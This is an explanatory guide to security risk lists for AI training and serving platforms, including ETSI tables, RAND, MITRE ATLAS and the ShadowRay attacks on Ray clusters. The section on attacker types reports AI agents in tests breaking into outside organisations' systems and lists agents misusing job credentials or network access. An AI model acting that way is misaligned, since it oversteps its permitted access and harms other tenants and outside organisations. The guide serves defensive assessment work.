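# Security risks to AI computing platforms: the risk lists for training and serving infrastructure and how to use them

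## What an AI computing platform is and what can be attacked on it

An AI computing platform is the shared hardware and software on which people train and run AI models. It supplies computing power, storage, network connections and an environment for running the models' code. Cloud companies rent such platforms to customers, while universities, laboratories and large firms run their own for many internal teams. Most of the cost is for accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs).

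Standards bodies publish risk lists for AI computing platforms, which give example threats and their consequences. An assessor can start from such a list, but an entry about theft of a model from storage, for example, means little until the assessor knows which storage is involved, what else is on it and who can access it. This section therefore describes the parts of the platform first, then what moves through them.

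### The three layers

*Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, divides a platform into a hardware layer, a basic software layer and an application enabling layer.

The hardware layer consists of processors (such as GPUs), memory, disks and network cards. The basic software layer controls that hardware and makes it available to the programs above. It includes the operating system, the chip maker's libraries and virtualisation software such as a container engine, which runs several programs on one operating system while giving each its own view of files and processes. The application enabling layer contains the frameworks developers use to write models, such as PyTorch, and the software that manages the whole platform. ETSI treats the hardware and basic software as the core and the application enabling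 layer as an optional extension, since its contents vary with the use.

The newer specification, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), keeps the three layers and adds scheduling components to its description of a typical platform. A scheduler is software that decides when each job runs and on which machines.

Tampering with a lower layer can endanger more of the platform. A tampered copy of PyTorch endangers the jobs that load it, while a tampered operating system endangers every container on that server, whatever framework each one uses. Operators configure and control all three layers through the management plane, which consists of accounts, interfaces and networks. ETSI recommends keeping the management network separate from the one that carries the service's data. The platform's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can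 reach it, including some that outsiders never see.

### From a submitted job to a finished model

A training job is a run of training code on allotted machines, together with its data, settings and saved states. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a large one in unusual detail. Beam has 501 billion parameters (also called weights), the learned numbers that make up a model, and its main training phase took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs.

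The job begins as a request to the scheduler. A developer submits a container image, which packages the training code with the libraries it needs, along with the settings and the credentials that the job will use to reach other services. Reflection built its scheduler on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. The specification for each workload gives the size of its machine groups, the number of groups and the lowest acceptable hardware health grade. The scheduler ranks all workloads in one strict order and pauses or moves lower-ranked jobs to make room for higher ones. An attacker might try to get computing time by running jobs on someone else's account or by raising the rank of their own jobs. They might also steal the container image for its code, or the credentials for the access they give to other services. Jobs depend heavily on those credentials,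 and one of Reflection's jobs crashed when its credentials expired in the middle of a run.

Then the job loads its data. Reflection kept its prepared datasets in cloud storage and copied them to a network file system inside the cluster, close to the GPUs. It had already converted the text to token numbers (a token is a word or a piece of one) so that no accelerator had to wait for the conversion. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes similar preparation on the Aurora supercomputer. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves at least two full copies of the dataset in places with different access rules, and someone who opens a file of token numbers will not notice that a document was altered. An attacker could steal the data at this step, or alter it to change what the model learns.

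The framework splits the computation across many accelerators because a model of this size does not fit on one. In every training step, the accelerators calculate how each parameter should change and exchange the results and the parameters themselves, so the traffic between them contains pieces of the model. In Reflection's cluster, this traffic travels at 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU inside a rack and 400 gigabits per second for each GPU between racks. The training code also legitimately opens network connections and reads files. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that an attacker who can alter that code may combine the two abilities to send out training data, credentials or any other file the code can access.

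An easier attack at this step is to make one part of the job stop. The accelerators advance together, so a single silent fault can hold up all of them. Reflection saw this happen without an attacker, when a bug in a communication library kept network card failures from surfacing as errors and the whole job hung until a watchdog program killed it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 400-billion-parameter model with an alarm set to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed step. Such an alarm catches a stall but would not catch a job that keeps running on corrupted data.

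The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a state from which it can resume. In Beam's main training phase, the job wrote a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes every 250 steps. Each one held the parameters, the optimiser state (the running figures that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter) and the job's position in the data. A thief needs only the parameters, which take up about one terabyte at two bytes each. The job also loaded a saved state whenever the trainer restarted. Reflection counted 103 recoveries during those 21.9 days, nearly five a day, so the job would soon have loaded a tampered checkpoint.

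At the end of training, someone picks a checkpoint, usually the latest, converts it to another file format and moves it to a store from which applications download it. Google advises treating that file as a program, because nobody can inspect billions of numbers by hand and any change to them can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. An attacker might steal the file or quietly swap it for another.

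### From a request to an answer

An inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests. According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), it sits between the web interface and the libraries that drive the GPUs, and it handles admission, scheduling, memory and output. A large service runs many copies of the model, each on its own accelerators, behind a shared gateway.

A user's request arrives at the gateway, usually with a key that identifies the paying account. An attacker who steals a key can use computing time at that customer's expense. Admission control accepts each request or holds it back, and a router sends each accepted request to one copy of the model, where it joins a queue.

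When a request's turn comes, the model reads the whole prompt at once (the prefill phase), then writes the answer token by token (the decode phase). It keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The server also processes many users' requests together in batches. As *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains, every request in a batch moves at the pace of the slowest operation in it, so one very long prompt can slow down other users' answers. If the caches fill the available memory, the server interrupts running requests, which must later recompute or reload what they lost. Serving engines break long prompts into chunks to reduce the slowdown, but an attacker still has a way to degrade the service without breaking in.

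An assessor who looks for user data only in the prompt and the answer will miss the cache, which derives from what users typed and can outlive the answer. *Simple is Better* (2026) describes servers that keep the cache in GPU or ordinary memory after generation has finished, in case a later request can reuse it. *Vesta* (2026) gives a cache size of 10 gigabytes for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model, Hy3. Because caches are so large, operators spread them over several tiers of memory, and some designs send them across the network from the machines that do prefill to those that do decode. The gateway may also hold an index of which copy has which prompt beginnings in its cache, as in the systems that *Lodestar* (2026) describes.

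Attackers may also want to steal the model parameters and the logs at this end of the platform. The parameters stay in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs, and an attacker who cannot reach that memory may still try to reconstruct the model by sending it many queries. Google points out that applications may store prompts and responses, including emails or calendar entries that a connected tool supplied, and that a model provider may keep its own logs as well.

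### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

ETSI defines an AI asset as anything related to AI that has value to an organisation, its operation and its continuity, such as a model, dataset or training script. Computing time, logs and credentials are also assets in the two paths above. Security practitioners sort harm to these assets into three categories, which ETSI's threat tables also use.

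Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. A competitor who copies tenant data or a checkpoint breaches it, and the owner may never find out, because the original is still there. Integrity means that only authorised people can change something. Tampering with training data breaches it, as does an intruder deleting the log entries that record his actions. Availability means that something is there and working when its users need it. It fails when a model file is deleted, a job stalls or a gateway is flooded with traffic.

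The same asset can need confidentiality, integrity and availability to very different degrees. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so the confidentiality of the finished file hardly matters, but its integrity matters to everyone who downloads it. Credentials are hard to place under one heading because a thief with the right one can read, alter or delete data. Stolen computing time is also hard to classify. An intruder who uses only idle accelerators leaks no secrets and delays no tenants, but somebody still has to pay for the computing time, so it is best recorded as a separate kind of loss.

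### Tenants, and an invented platform

A tenant is a person, team or company that shares the platform with others and should be kept isolated from them. Customers of an ordinary web application mostly send it data, but tenants of an AI computing platform send it programs, because training a model means running their own code at full speed on the machines. An attacker may therefore start with a valid account and permission to run code, close to other tenants' work. Defences that only monitor the outer boundary don't stop such an attacker, who is already inside it.

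Besides servers, the tenants share the scheduler, file storage, network and management plane, and on some platforms two tenants share one accelerator. ETSI requires that no tenant be able to access another's content or exceed its own quota, and adds that a tenant should find it difficult even to infer that another exists. The measures meant to achieve this are called isolation. Tenants also depend on the operator. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues trained Arcee AI's model on clusters that another company, Prime Intellect, managed.

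Every worked example from here on uses the same platform. It is invented, and so are its prices. It has 128 servers with 8 accelerators each, 1,024 in all, and an accelerator costs $2 per hour, so the whole platform costs $2,048 per hour. It has four tenants:

- Tenant A trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 768 accelerators, the equivalent of 96 full servers. That comes to $1,536 per hour, or $36,864 per day.
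- Tenants B and C fine-tune models, which means that they take existing models and train them further on smaller datasets of their own.
- Tenant D serves a model to the public.

B, C and D have the remaining 256 accelerators between them. Tenant A's job is a realistic size, though it runs on slightly too few machines. Arcee's model also has 400 billion parameters, and its training ran on 2,048 GPUs. If A's checkpoints hold as many bytes per parameter as Beam's, each takes up about 6 terabytes. The parameters alone, at two bytes each, account for 0.8 terabytes of that.

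### Threat, vulnerability and risk

People use "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" loosely, and an assessment that mixes them up is hard to act on. A threat is something that could cause harm, usually a person with a motive and the means to act. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let the harm happen. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

Suppose the threat is an intruder who has stolen the password of someone at tenant B and wants to do damage. The vulnerability is a careless setting on the shared file storage that lets any tenant's job delete files in tenant A's checkpoint folder. The risk is that the intruder finds the folder and empties it, and its size also depends on how recently A copied its checkpoints elsewhere. If the last copy is three days old, A must repeat 72 hours of training, which costs $110,592 in accelerator time. If A copies a checkpoint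 elsewhere every six hours, the repeated training costs at most $9,216.

The distinction is useful because each of the three calls for a different remedy. Correcting the folder's permissions removes the vulnerability, but the intruder still has access and can try something else. Cancelling the stolen password shuts out this intruder but leaves the folder open to the next. More frequent backups do neither, but they reduce the loss from deletion by more than 90%. They would not help if the intruder copied the parameters instead of deleting them.

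A risk list can supply only some of this. ETSI's tables, for instance, describe each threat and its consequence but not its likelihood, which depends on who the tenants are and how somebody configured that folder.

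## Choosing a risk list and fitting it to the platform

Several organisations publish risk lists that an assessor could use, but none covers every part of the invented platform. Two lists, one in ETSI's 2023 framework and one in an annex to a Chinese national standard, deal with AI computing platforms as a whole. The rest deal with a single asset, such as model parameters, or with attacks on AI systems of any kind.

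ETSI's list is the best starting point for most platforms. Anyone can download the full text, and it focuses on data centres and similar sites, including those with several tenants. It still needs a lot of editing, partly because it has no entry on the scheduler.

### ETSI's two tables

ETSI sorts 16 threats to the platform itself into seven categories.

| Category | Entries | What the attacker does | Effect on AI assets |
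|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | 1 | Destroys the platform, for example by fire or water | Direct |
| Outsider manipulation | 2–4 | Gets in through a physical port or a remote interface, or exploits a known vulnerability | Indirect |
| Insider manipulation | 5–6 | Uses a legitimate account to gain extra permissions, or a legitimate container or device to attack other users | Indirect |
| Tampering | 7–9 | Alters the system clock, alters firmware or software, or installs malicious software | Indirect |
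| Data attack | 10–11 | Steals a disk, or alters or deletes stored data | Direct |
| Communication attack | 12–15 | Floods an interface, exploits a flaw in it, eavesdrops, or poses as someone else | Direct, except for the interface flaw |
| Occupation | 16 | Takes complete control by physical means or by deceiving people | Direct |

An effect is direct when the attack itself harms an AI asset, as when someone steals a disk with a model on it. It is indirect when the attack only puts the attacker in a position to harm the assets later. Nine of the 16 entries are indirect, but that doesn't make them less serious. For example, ETSI marks entry 6 as indirect, even though the consequence it lists is that malicious users can steal or alter the assets of other users on the same platform.

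The other table lists 21 threats to the assets: eight to models, six to training datasets, five to training scripts, and one each to testing data and inference data (the data that passes through a running model). ETSI also gives the security goal each threat affects, which is confidentiality for seven, integrity for eight and availability for six.

The entries on models are the most thorough. An attacker may steal or alter the parameters in storage or memory, recover a carelessly deleted model, insert a forged one, delete the file or destroy the disk. The entries on training datasets are similar but don't cover memory. Testing data has only one entry, on tampering, which can let a faulty model pass its tests. Inference data also has only one, on eavesdropping.

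The entries on training scripts need correcting. The only consequence the table lists for an attacker altering a script is that training takes longer and uses more resources. This greatly understates the risk, because an altered script could also send the job's data and credentials to an attacker, as Google warns. The entries on deleting a training script and deleting a training dataset also contain copying errors, since both describe the attacker deleting "the model file".

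The tables work best in pairs, because a platform entry describes how attackers get into position and an asset entry describes what they do next. For the intruder who used tenant B's stolen password to empty tenant A's checkpoint folder, platform entry 6 covers the move from B's job to A's files, and the asset entry on deleting a model covers the damage. Either entry alone is too vague to check, but with both, the assessor can test whether one of B's jobs can delete a file in A's folder.

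ETSI warns that the tables are not exhaustive, and the same document describes four attacks that have no entry of their own. The clause on recovering interrupted training covers starving a training job of resources and causing faults in the accelerators. The clause on serving covers adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err, and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it. The closest entry, on malicious software, mentions exhausted resources as a consequence.

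Neither table mentions the scheduler. The document mentions scheduling only in passing, as when it suggests moving an interrupted training job onto spare accelerators. ETSI adopted the 2023 threat analysis "without change" for its 2026 specification, which therefore has the same gap.

Assessors who work backwards from this document's recommended measures would miss two threats, physical destruction and complete takeover, because ETSI puts the measures against them out of scope.

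### The Chinese standard

China's standards authorities issued *GB/T 45958-2025* (2025), a recommended but not compulsory security framework for AI computing platforms, on 1 August 2025. It took effect on 1 February 2026. Huawei is listed first among its many drafting organisations, which also include telecoms companies, universities and research institutes of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard has a resource layer, a scheduling layer and an application support layer, with a section on the security functions of each. The separate scheduling layer is an improvement on ETSI's structure, because anyone who works through the standard layer by layer will reach the scheduler. One chapter also assigns duties to four roles: platform provider, data provider, model provider and application provider. Going by the names alone, the operator of the invented platform is the platform provider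 and tenant D is an application provider, while A, B and C provide both data and models.

The risk examples are in Annex A.2, but the public excerpt, from a company that sells translations, stops before the annex. The excerpt's contents page lists the annex as informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. The annex starts on page 8 and the next one on page 11, so the examples fill about three pages at most. The contents page does not make clear how many examples there are or whether they follow the three layers. An assessor who wants to use them needs the full text, which costs $369 from the seller in an English version translated to order.

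The consultation draft is a poor substitute for the final text because the standard seems to have changed a good deal in two years. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the committee sought comments on the draft between 15 May and 14 July 2023, and the draft covered security modules and service interfaces, among other things. The final contents page lists no chapter on either, but it does list chapters on security management and on the four roles.

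### Lists with other purposes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of the most advanced models' parameters. It leaves out tampering, outages, and the theft of training data or source code.

Within those limits, it is far more detailed than ETSI's tables. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, another law firm's summary, counts 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to reach the parameters) in nine categories. One category, running unauthorised code, includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The corresponding entry in ETSI's table mentions only known vulnerabilities. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that the researchers identified at least five environments in which parameters need protection: training, research, internal use, public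 interfaces and installations on customers' premises.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. They kept an attack vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases without public evidence. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector would be for attackers at five levels of capability, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. These scores are informed guesses, because each is a rough average of opinions and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with a benchmark set of measures for each.

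This list suits tenant A, whose model may be the most expensive secret on the invented platform, but it would not help the operator find out whether someone could delete A's checkpoints. A sequel, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the same framework to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 attack vectors. Much of that know-how is in documents, conversations and people's heads, so an assessment of the platform can cover only the part in training scripts and other stored files.

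MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. It groups attacks by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access to a model. Each aim is called a "tactic", and each way of achieving it is a "technique". The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for November. By May 2026, MITRE had switched to monthly releases and was expanding the catalogue's coverage of AI agents and large language models (MITRE, 2026).

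The catalogue also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting. ETSI's tables have no such grades, so an assessor can't tell from them whether an attack has ever happened. But the catalogue is organized by the attacker's aims, which makes it awkward for reviewing a platform part by part. RAND drew on the catalogue but decided against its structure, partly because the extra terminology could confuse readers from outside the security industry.

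Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has a guide for a broad audience, including people with no background in AI security. It describes eleven kinds of attack, from model extraction to Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one part of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring part flip. Staff could read it as an introduction before their first assessment, but they would still have to work out where each attack could happen on their own platform.

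The table compares the lists by the parts of a platform they cover. A dash marks a point to check in the list's full text.

| Part of the platform | ETSI | *GB/T 45958-2025* | RAND | MITRE ATLAS | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | Data and scripts, but not checkpoints | – | Theft of parameters only | – | – |
| Model parameters | Theft, tampering and loss | – | Theft only | Gaining access to models | Model extraction |
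| Scheduling | No entry | Security functions for a whole layer; risk examples – | – | – | – |
| Serving | Flooding, eavesdropping and interface flaws | – | Theft of parameters only | – | – |
| Firmware | Tampering | – | – | – | – |

For the invented platform, the assessor uses ETSI's tables as the base and RAND's attack vectors as a second check on tenant A's parameters.

### Drawing the platform

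Before editing the list, the assessor needs to draw a diagram of the platform. It shows every place where data is stored or code runs, with an arrow for everything that moves between those places, such as job requests, datasets, checkpoints, prompts and administrators' commands. The assessor then marks the trust boundaries, which are the lines where something passes from one party's control to another's, so the receiving side has to check who sent it and whether they were allowed to.

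Suppose that the operator of the invented platform owns the building, that tenants B and C sometimes have jobs on the same server, and that tenant A copies its checkpoints to an outside storage company. The drawing then has seven trust boundaries:

- Between the internet and tenant D's gateway. Prompts and account keys come in, and answers go out.
- Between the tenants' developers and the scheduler. Container images, settings and credentials come in.
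- Between running jobs and the shared storage and network. Each tenant's code reads and writes files that sit close to other tenants' files.
- Between two tenants on one server. Nothing should cross here.
- Between the administrators and the management plane. Their commands can change almost anything on the platform.
- Between suppliers and the platform. Firmware, drivers, libraries and ready-made models come in.
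- Between the platform and the outside world. A's checkpoints leave for the storage company, and jobs open network connections of their own.

The boundary between B and C belongs on the drawing because an attacker may find a path across it that the designers never planned. It is easy to leave out, since no arrow crosses it.

It is better to make a drawing like this with an administrator, following one real job and one real request from start to finish and asking at each step which account the software uses and where copies remain. Drawings copied from the design documents go wrong. The design may, for example, show one dataset where the platform holds two copies.

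### Naming the attackers

Each entry in the risk list needs to name a type of attacker, because an action that is trivial for one attacker can be impossible for another. Five types are enough for most platforms, and they differ in where the attacker starts.

An outsider has no account. On the invented platform, an outsider can reach D's public gateway and any login pages the operator exposes to the internet. ETSI's outsider entries also include physical ports, which an outsider could reach only by entering the building.

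A tenant starts with a valid account. ETSI puts most of what a hostile tenant could do under "insider manipulation", which is confusing because "insider" usually means an employee. Someone who steals B's password starts as an outsider and then acts as a tenant. The assessor can write one entry for the theft and another for what the thief does with the password, because different measures stop each.

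An insider works for the operator or for one of the tenants. The operator's administrators have the widest access, and a technician who replaces broken disks may be able to leave with one. ETSI describes that theft in entry 10 but lists it under "data attack", so an assessor who looks for insiders only under the insider heading will miss it.

A supplier provides something that the platform runs or stores, such as firmware, a library or a container image. Suppliers need no account on the platform, because the operator or a tenant installs their product. A supplier may also be a victim, if someone has broken into its systems and altered what it ships. ETSI's entry on altered firmware and software would cover a component that arrives already altered, but it does not mention suppliers.

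The fifth type is a running AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had got into the systems of outside organisations. MITRE points out that such agents can make decisions and act with less human oversight, which creates new opportunities for attackers. Agents deserve their own line in the assessment because, contrary to an assumption behind the other types, a job can do something no person asked for even when the tenant who started it is honest, its credentials are valid and nobody has broken in. Login checks don't help in that case. On the invented platform, this concerns tenant A if it lets its model run commands during training, and tenant D if the model it serves can use tools.

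An assessor can infer little about an attacker's skill or money from the attacker's starting point. An outsider may be a teenager or an intelligence agency, and measures that stop the teenager may not slow the agency down. RAND's five capability levels are useful for this even to assessors who ignore the rest of its list. Next to each type of attacker, the assessor writes the highest level that the platform should withstand. The operator of the invented platform might aim to withstand organised criminals at D's gateway, while tenant A might worry about a foreign state. If the two have different levels in mind, they should find out before A's model is on the machines.

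### Striking out entries

An assessor should remove an entry from the risk list only when the asset or the path to it doesn't exist. Assessors commonly remove entries for two other reasons, both mistaken.

A threat should stay on the list even if a measure against it is already in place. For example, ETSI recommends disabling or restricting JTAG, a port that engineers use to test chips. If the operator has disabled it on all 128 servers, the entry on physical ports should stay with that measure noted next to it, because a replacement server may arrive with the port switched on.

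An entry should stay on the list even if the attack seems unlikely, because likelihood is rated later. If someone strikes the entry out early, it never gets a rating, and the next assessor can't tell that anyone considered it.

The assessor must keep all 16 platform entries. Which asset entries apply depends on the tenant, so the assessor checks all 21 for each of the four tenants, making 84 combinations. Tenant D brings a finished model and neither trains nor tests anything on the platform, so the six entries on training data, the one on testing data and the five on training scripts don't apply, leaving nine. Tenants A, B and C serve no users on the platform, so each loses the entry on inference data and keeps 20. This leaves 69 combinations.

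Some entries stay but need narrower wording. Tenant B starts from an open-weight model, and RAND's report excludes such models because securing individual copies no longer has any value. But B's fine-tuned version is private, so the entry on theft from storage stays, with a note that it covers only that version. The entry on tampering applies to both models, since an altered starting model would compromise everything B builds on it.

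Other entries are duplicates. Physical destruction appears once among the platform entries and three more times among the asset entries, for models, training data and scripts. A fire in the storage room would destroy all of these, so a single entry that lists all the losses is easier to work with. If the operator already has a separate fire and building assessment, the entry should name that assessment and the person responsible for it.

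### Adding what is missing

The assessor can then look for gaps by pairing each boundary in the drawing with each type of attacker. The invented platform has seven boundaries and five types of attacker, which makes 35 pairs. For each pair, the assessor asks what that attacker could do at that boundary and writes down either an entry or the reason there is none. For instance, an outsider can't act at the boundary between B and C without first becoming a tenant, so that pair needs no entry of its own. Most pairs take a minute or two, and the assessor is finished when every pair has been considered, unlike in an open discussion about what might go wrong, which has no natural end.

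The scheduler shows why this is better than reading down a list. ETSI has an entry for someone who gets in through a remote interface without permission, and another for a user who gains more permissions than allowed. Suppose the scheduler accepts whatever rank a job's settings contain, and tenant C requests the highest rank for all its jobs. C is using its own account and has not broken into anything, so neither entry fits. But anyone who considers the pair "tenant, at the boundary with the scheduler" will quickly find the problem.

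For the invented platform, the search produces additions such as these:

| Attacker | Action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Raises the rank of its own jobs, or runs them on another tenant's account | Other tenants' jobs wait, or another tenant pays |
| Tenant | Floods the shared network until tenant A's job stalls | A loses up to $1,536 of accelerator time per hour |
| Tenant | Replaces a checkpoint that A's job will load | A trains on from an altered model |
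| Tenant | Reads the credentials of another tenant's job | Access to every service that the credentials open |
| Outsider | Sends D's model many queries in order to reconstruct it | A rival obtains an approximate copy |
| Outsider | Sends very long prompts to D's gateway | Slow or interrupted answers for other users |
| Insider | Reads users' data that remains in the key-value cache | Private prompts leak |
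| Insider | Deletes the log entries that record his own actions | Nobody can reconstruct what happened |
| Supplier | Delivers a library that contains malicious code | Every job that loads it is at risk |
| AI agent | Uses its job's credentials or network access for something that nobody intended | Damage to other tenants or to outside organisations |

The last entry involves an attack that starts on the platform and harms someone else. Such attacks are missing from ETSI's tables, which cover only harm to the platform and the assets on it. They needn't involve an agent. A tenant could rent accelerators to crack stolen passwords without harming any asset on the platform. The operator may still face angry victims and the police, so the assessor should add harm to outsiders as a type of loss, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

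Each entry also needs an owner, and the four roles in *GB/T 45958-2025* are a convenient way to assign one, even outside China. For example, the operator runs the network that D's gateway sits on, and D runs the software that answers the requests, so each may assume that the other is watching for floods of traffic. If the entry names D as the application provider responsible for limits per account, and the operator as the platform provider responsible for the network in front of the gateway, both can object to the assignment before an incident.

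## Abuse of job submission and scheduling

The risk lists are little help in assessing the scheduler, although every tenant must be able to send it instructions. Even in *GB/T 45958-2025*, the section on the scheduling layer is less than a page long.

An abuser can run jobs without permission, take more than a fair share of the machines, starve or evict other tenants' jobs, or steer a job onto a victim's machine.

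### How a job gets its machines

Before admitting a job to the queue, the scheduler checks which account is submitting it, whether that account may run jobs, and whether the request fits within the account's quota, a limit on how much the account can hold or use.

The scheduler then ranks the waiting jobs. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and research clusters, can score each job on factors such as how long it has waited, how much of the computing resources its account has used recently and which priority class the user asked for.

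In the next step, placement, the scheduler looks for machines with enough free accelerators. A large training job needs all of its accelerators at once, so the scheduler starts either the whole job or none of it. This is called gang scheduling. While a large job waits for enough machines to come free, many schedulers use the idle ones for short jobs that should finish in time, which is called backfilling.

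Some schedulers also stop a running job to make room for a higher-priority one, which is called preemption. The stopped job loses any work done since its last checkpoint.

Most of the information behind these decisions comes from the user's own request:

| What the user supplies | What it affects | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | Admission and billing | Submit a job in someone else's name |
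| Number of accelerators, CPUs and gigabytes | Admission and placement | Hold more than the job needs |
| Time limit | Backfilling | Understate it to start sooner |
| Priority class | Ranking and preemption | Label ordinary work as urgent |
| Names or properties of machines | Placement | Pick the machine where a victim's job runs |

For each item in this table, an assessor can ask the administrator what happens if a user lies about it. Administrators often reply that nobody has tried this.

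### Running jobs without permission

The best-documented case involves Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines and has its own scheduler. Ray's job interface accepts commands over the network and runs them on the cluster. For years it could not check who sent a command, so anyone who could reach the interface could run any code there.

Security researchers reported this flaw in late 2023 along with four others, and it was listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed the other four but refused to call this one a vulnerability. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run other people's code and that operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It had not added authentication because users might trust it too much, but it promised to add it later as an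 extra layer. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the flaw as disputed.

Attackers soon began using it. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described the first campaign, which the company named ShadowRay. Its researchers found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which already had cryptocurrency miners or remote-control programs on them. Mining earns digital currency through large amounts of computation, and attackers who mine on hijacked accelerators don't have to pay for them. The clusters also gave access to production databases, private login keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

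Oligo says that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay* also dates the campaign from September 2023, but it takes that date from Oligo, whose evidence is indirect. The first miner Oligo's researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The address it connected to had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, which suggests but doesn't prove that the campaign began before February.

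A larger wave of attacks followed. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of these servers were compromised, though the count is often misread as the number of victims. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Still, the individual cases are detailed and serious. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could reach a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Elsewhere, they took the credentials for a production database.

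Anyscale's position is consistent, because a program that runs code on request needs outside protection to be safe on the open internet. But Anyscale left that protection to people who often didn't know they needed it. According to Oligo, many of the templates that companies used to deploy Ray made the interface reachable from outside by default, and vulnerability scanners tended to skip the flaw because it was disputed. After the first campaign, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the clusters as misconfigured and offered a tool that checks for open ports. The tool can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards traffic to Ray from a different port.

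The maintainers have since changed course and added token authentication, which requires each request to carry a secret, in version 2.52.0 (November 2025). It was off by default, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classed that default as a vulnerability, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 turns authentication on for every cluster unless the operator opts out.

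Keeping the cluster off the internet would not have been enough. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes another Ray flaw, which let a malicious web page run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer visited the page while running Ray. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. An assessor who checks only the production cluster would miss developers' laptops, which may hold credentials for the platform.

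Slurm, by contrast, checks who submits each job. Most installations leave that check to a separate service called MUNGE, which issues and verifies credentials with a secret key. In February 2026, MUNGE's developer disclosed a flaw that let a local attacker extract key material from the service's memory (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). The attacker could then forge credentials for any user, including the root administrator account, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*. A local attacker is someone who can already run code on the machine, which on a shared cluster may include every tenant. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, told sites to treat the flaw as seriously as one that gives a local user full control.

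Version 0.5.18 of MUNGE fixes the flaw, but an attacker who already has the old key can keep using it until the operator replaces it. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research sites, warned that replacing the key requires stopping MUNGE across the whole cluster, which disrupts running jobs that need to authenticate. If this left the invented platform idle for two hours, the lost accelerator time would cost $4,096.

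Slurm's own code has had flaws too. SchedMD's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* announced several security fixes in September 2026. One fixed a flaw in the tool that copies files to a job's machines, which could let a user write a file to a location that should have been off limits. Debian's *CVE-2026-65107* lists a fixed package for the newer "trixie" release of the operating system but still marks the older "bookworm" release as vulnerable. An operator who relies on Debian for updates should check whether the installed package includes the fix.

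The clearest sign of an unauthorised job is a difference between the scheduler's records and what the accelerators are doing. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a hidden miner using 23.9 gigabytes of accelerator memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% use. The attackers also limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention. Because the dashboard may be wrong, the operator should take readings on each server with the chip maker's tools and match them to known jobs. Other signs include jobs from unfamiliar addresses, long-lived connections to outside servers, and one small job pinned to every machine in turn, which is how the attackers spread through Ray clusters.

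The obvious control is to authenticate job submissions, which leaves no accelerators idle in normal operation, but some methods are weaker than others. Ray's ordinary token is a single secret for the whole cluster. According to Ray's documentation, it never expires and is stored in a plain-text file by default. If four tenants share the token, the operator can't tell from it which of them sent a job, and to remove one tenant, the operator has to give the other three a new token. On Kubernetes, the operator can instead have Ray accept separate accounts with their own permissions.

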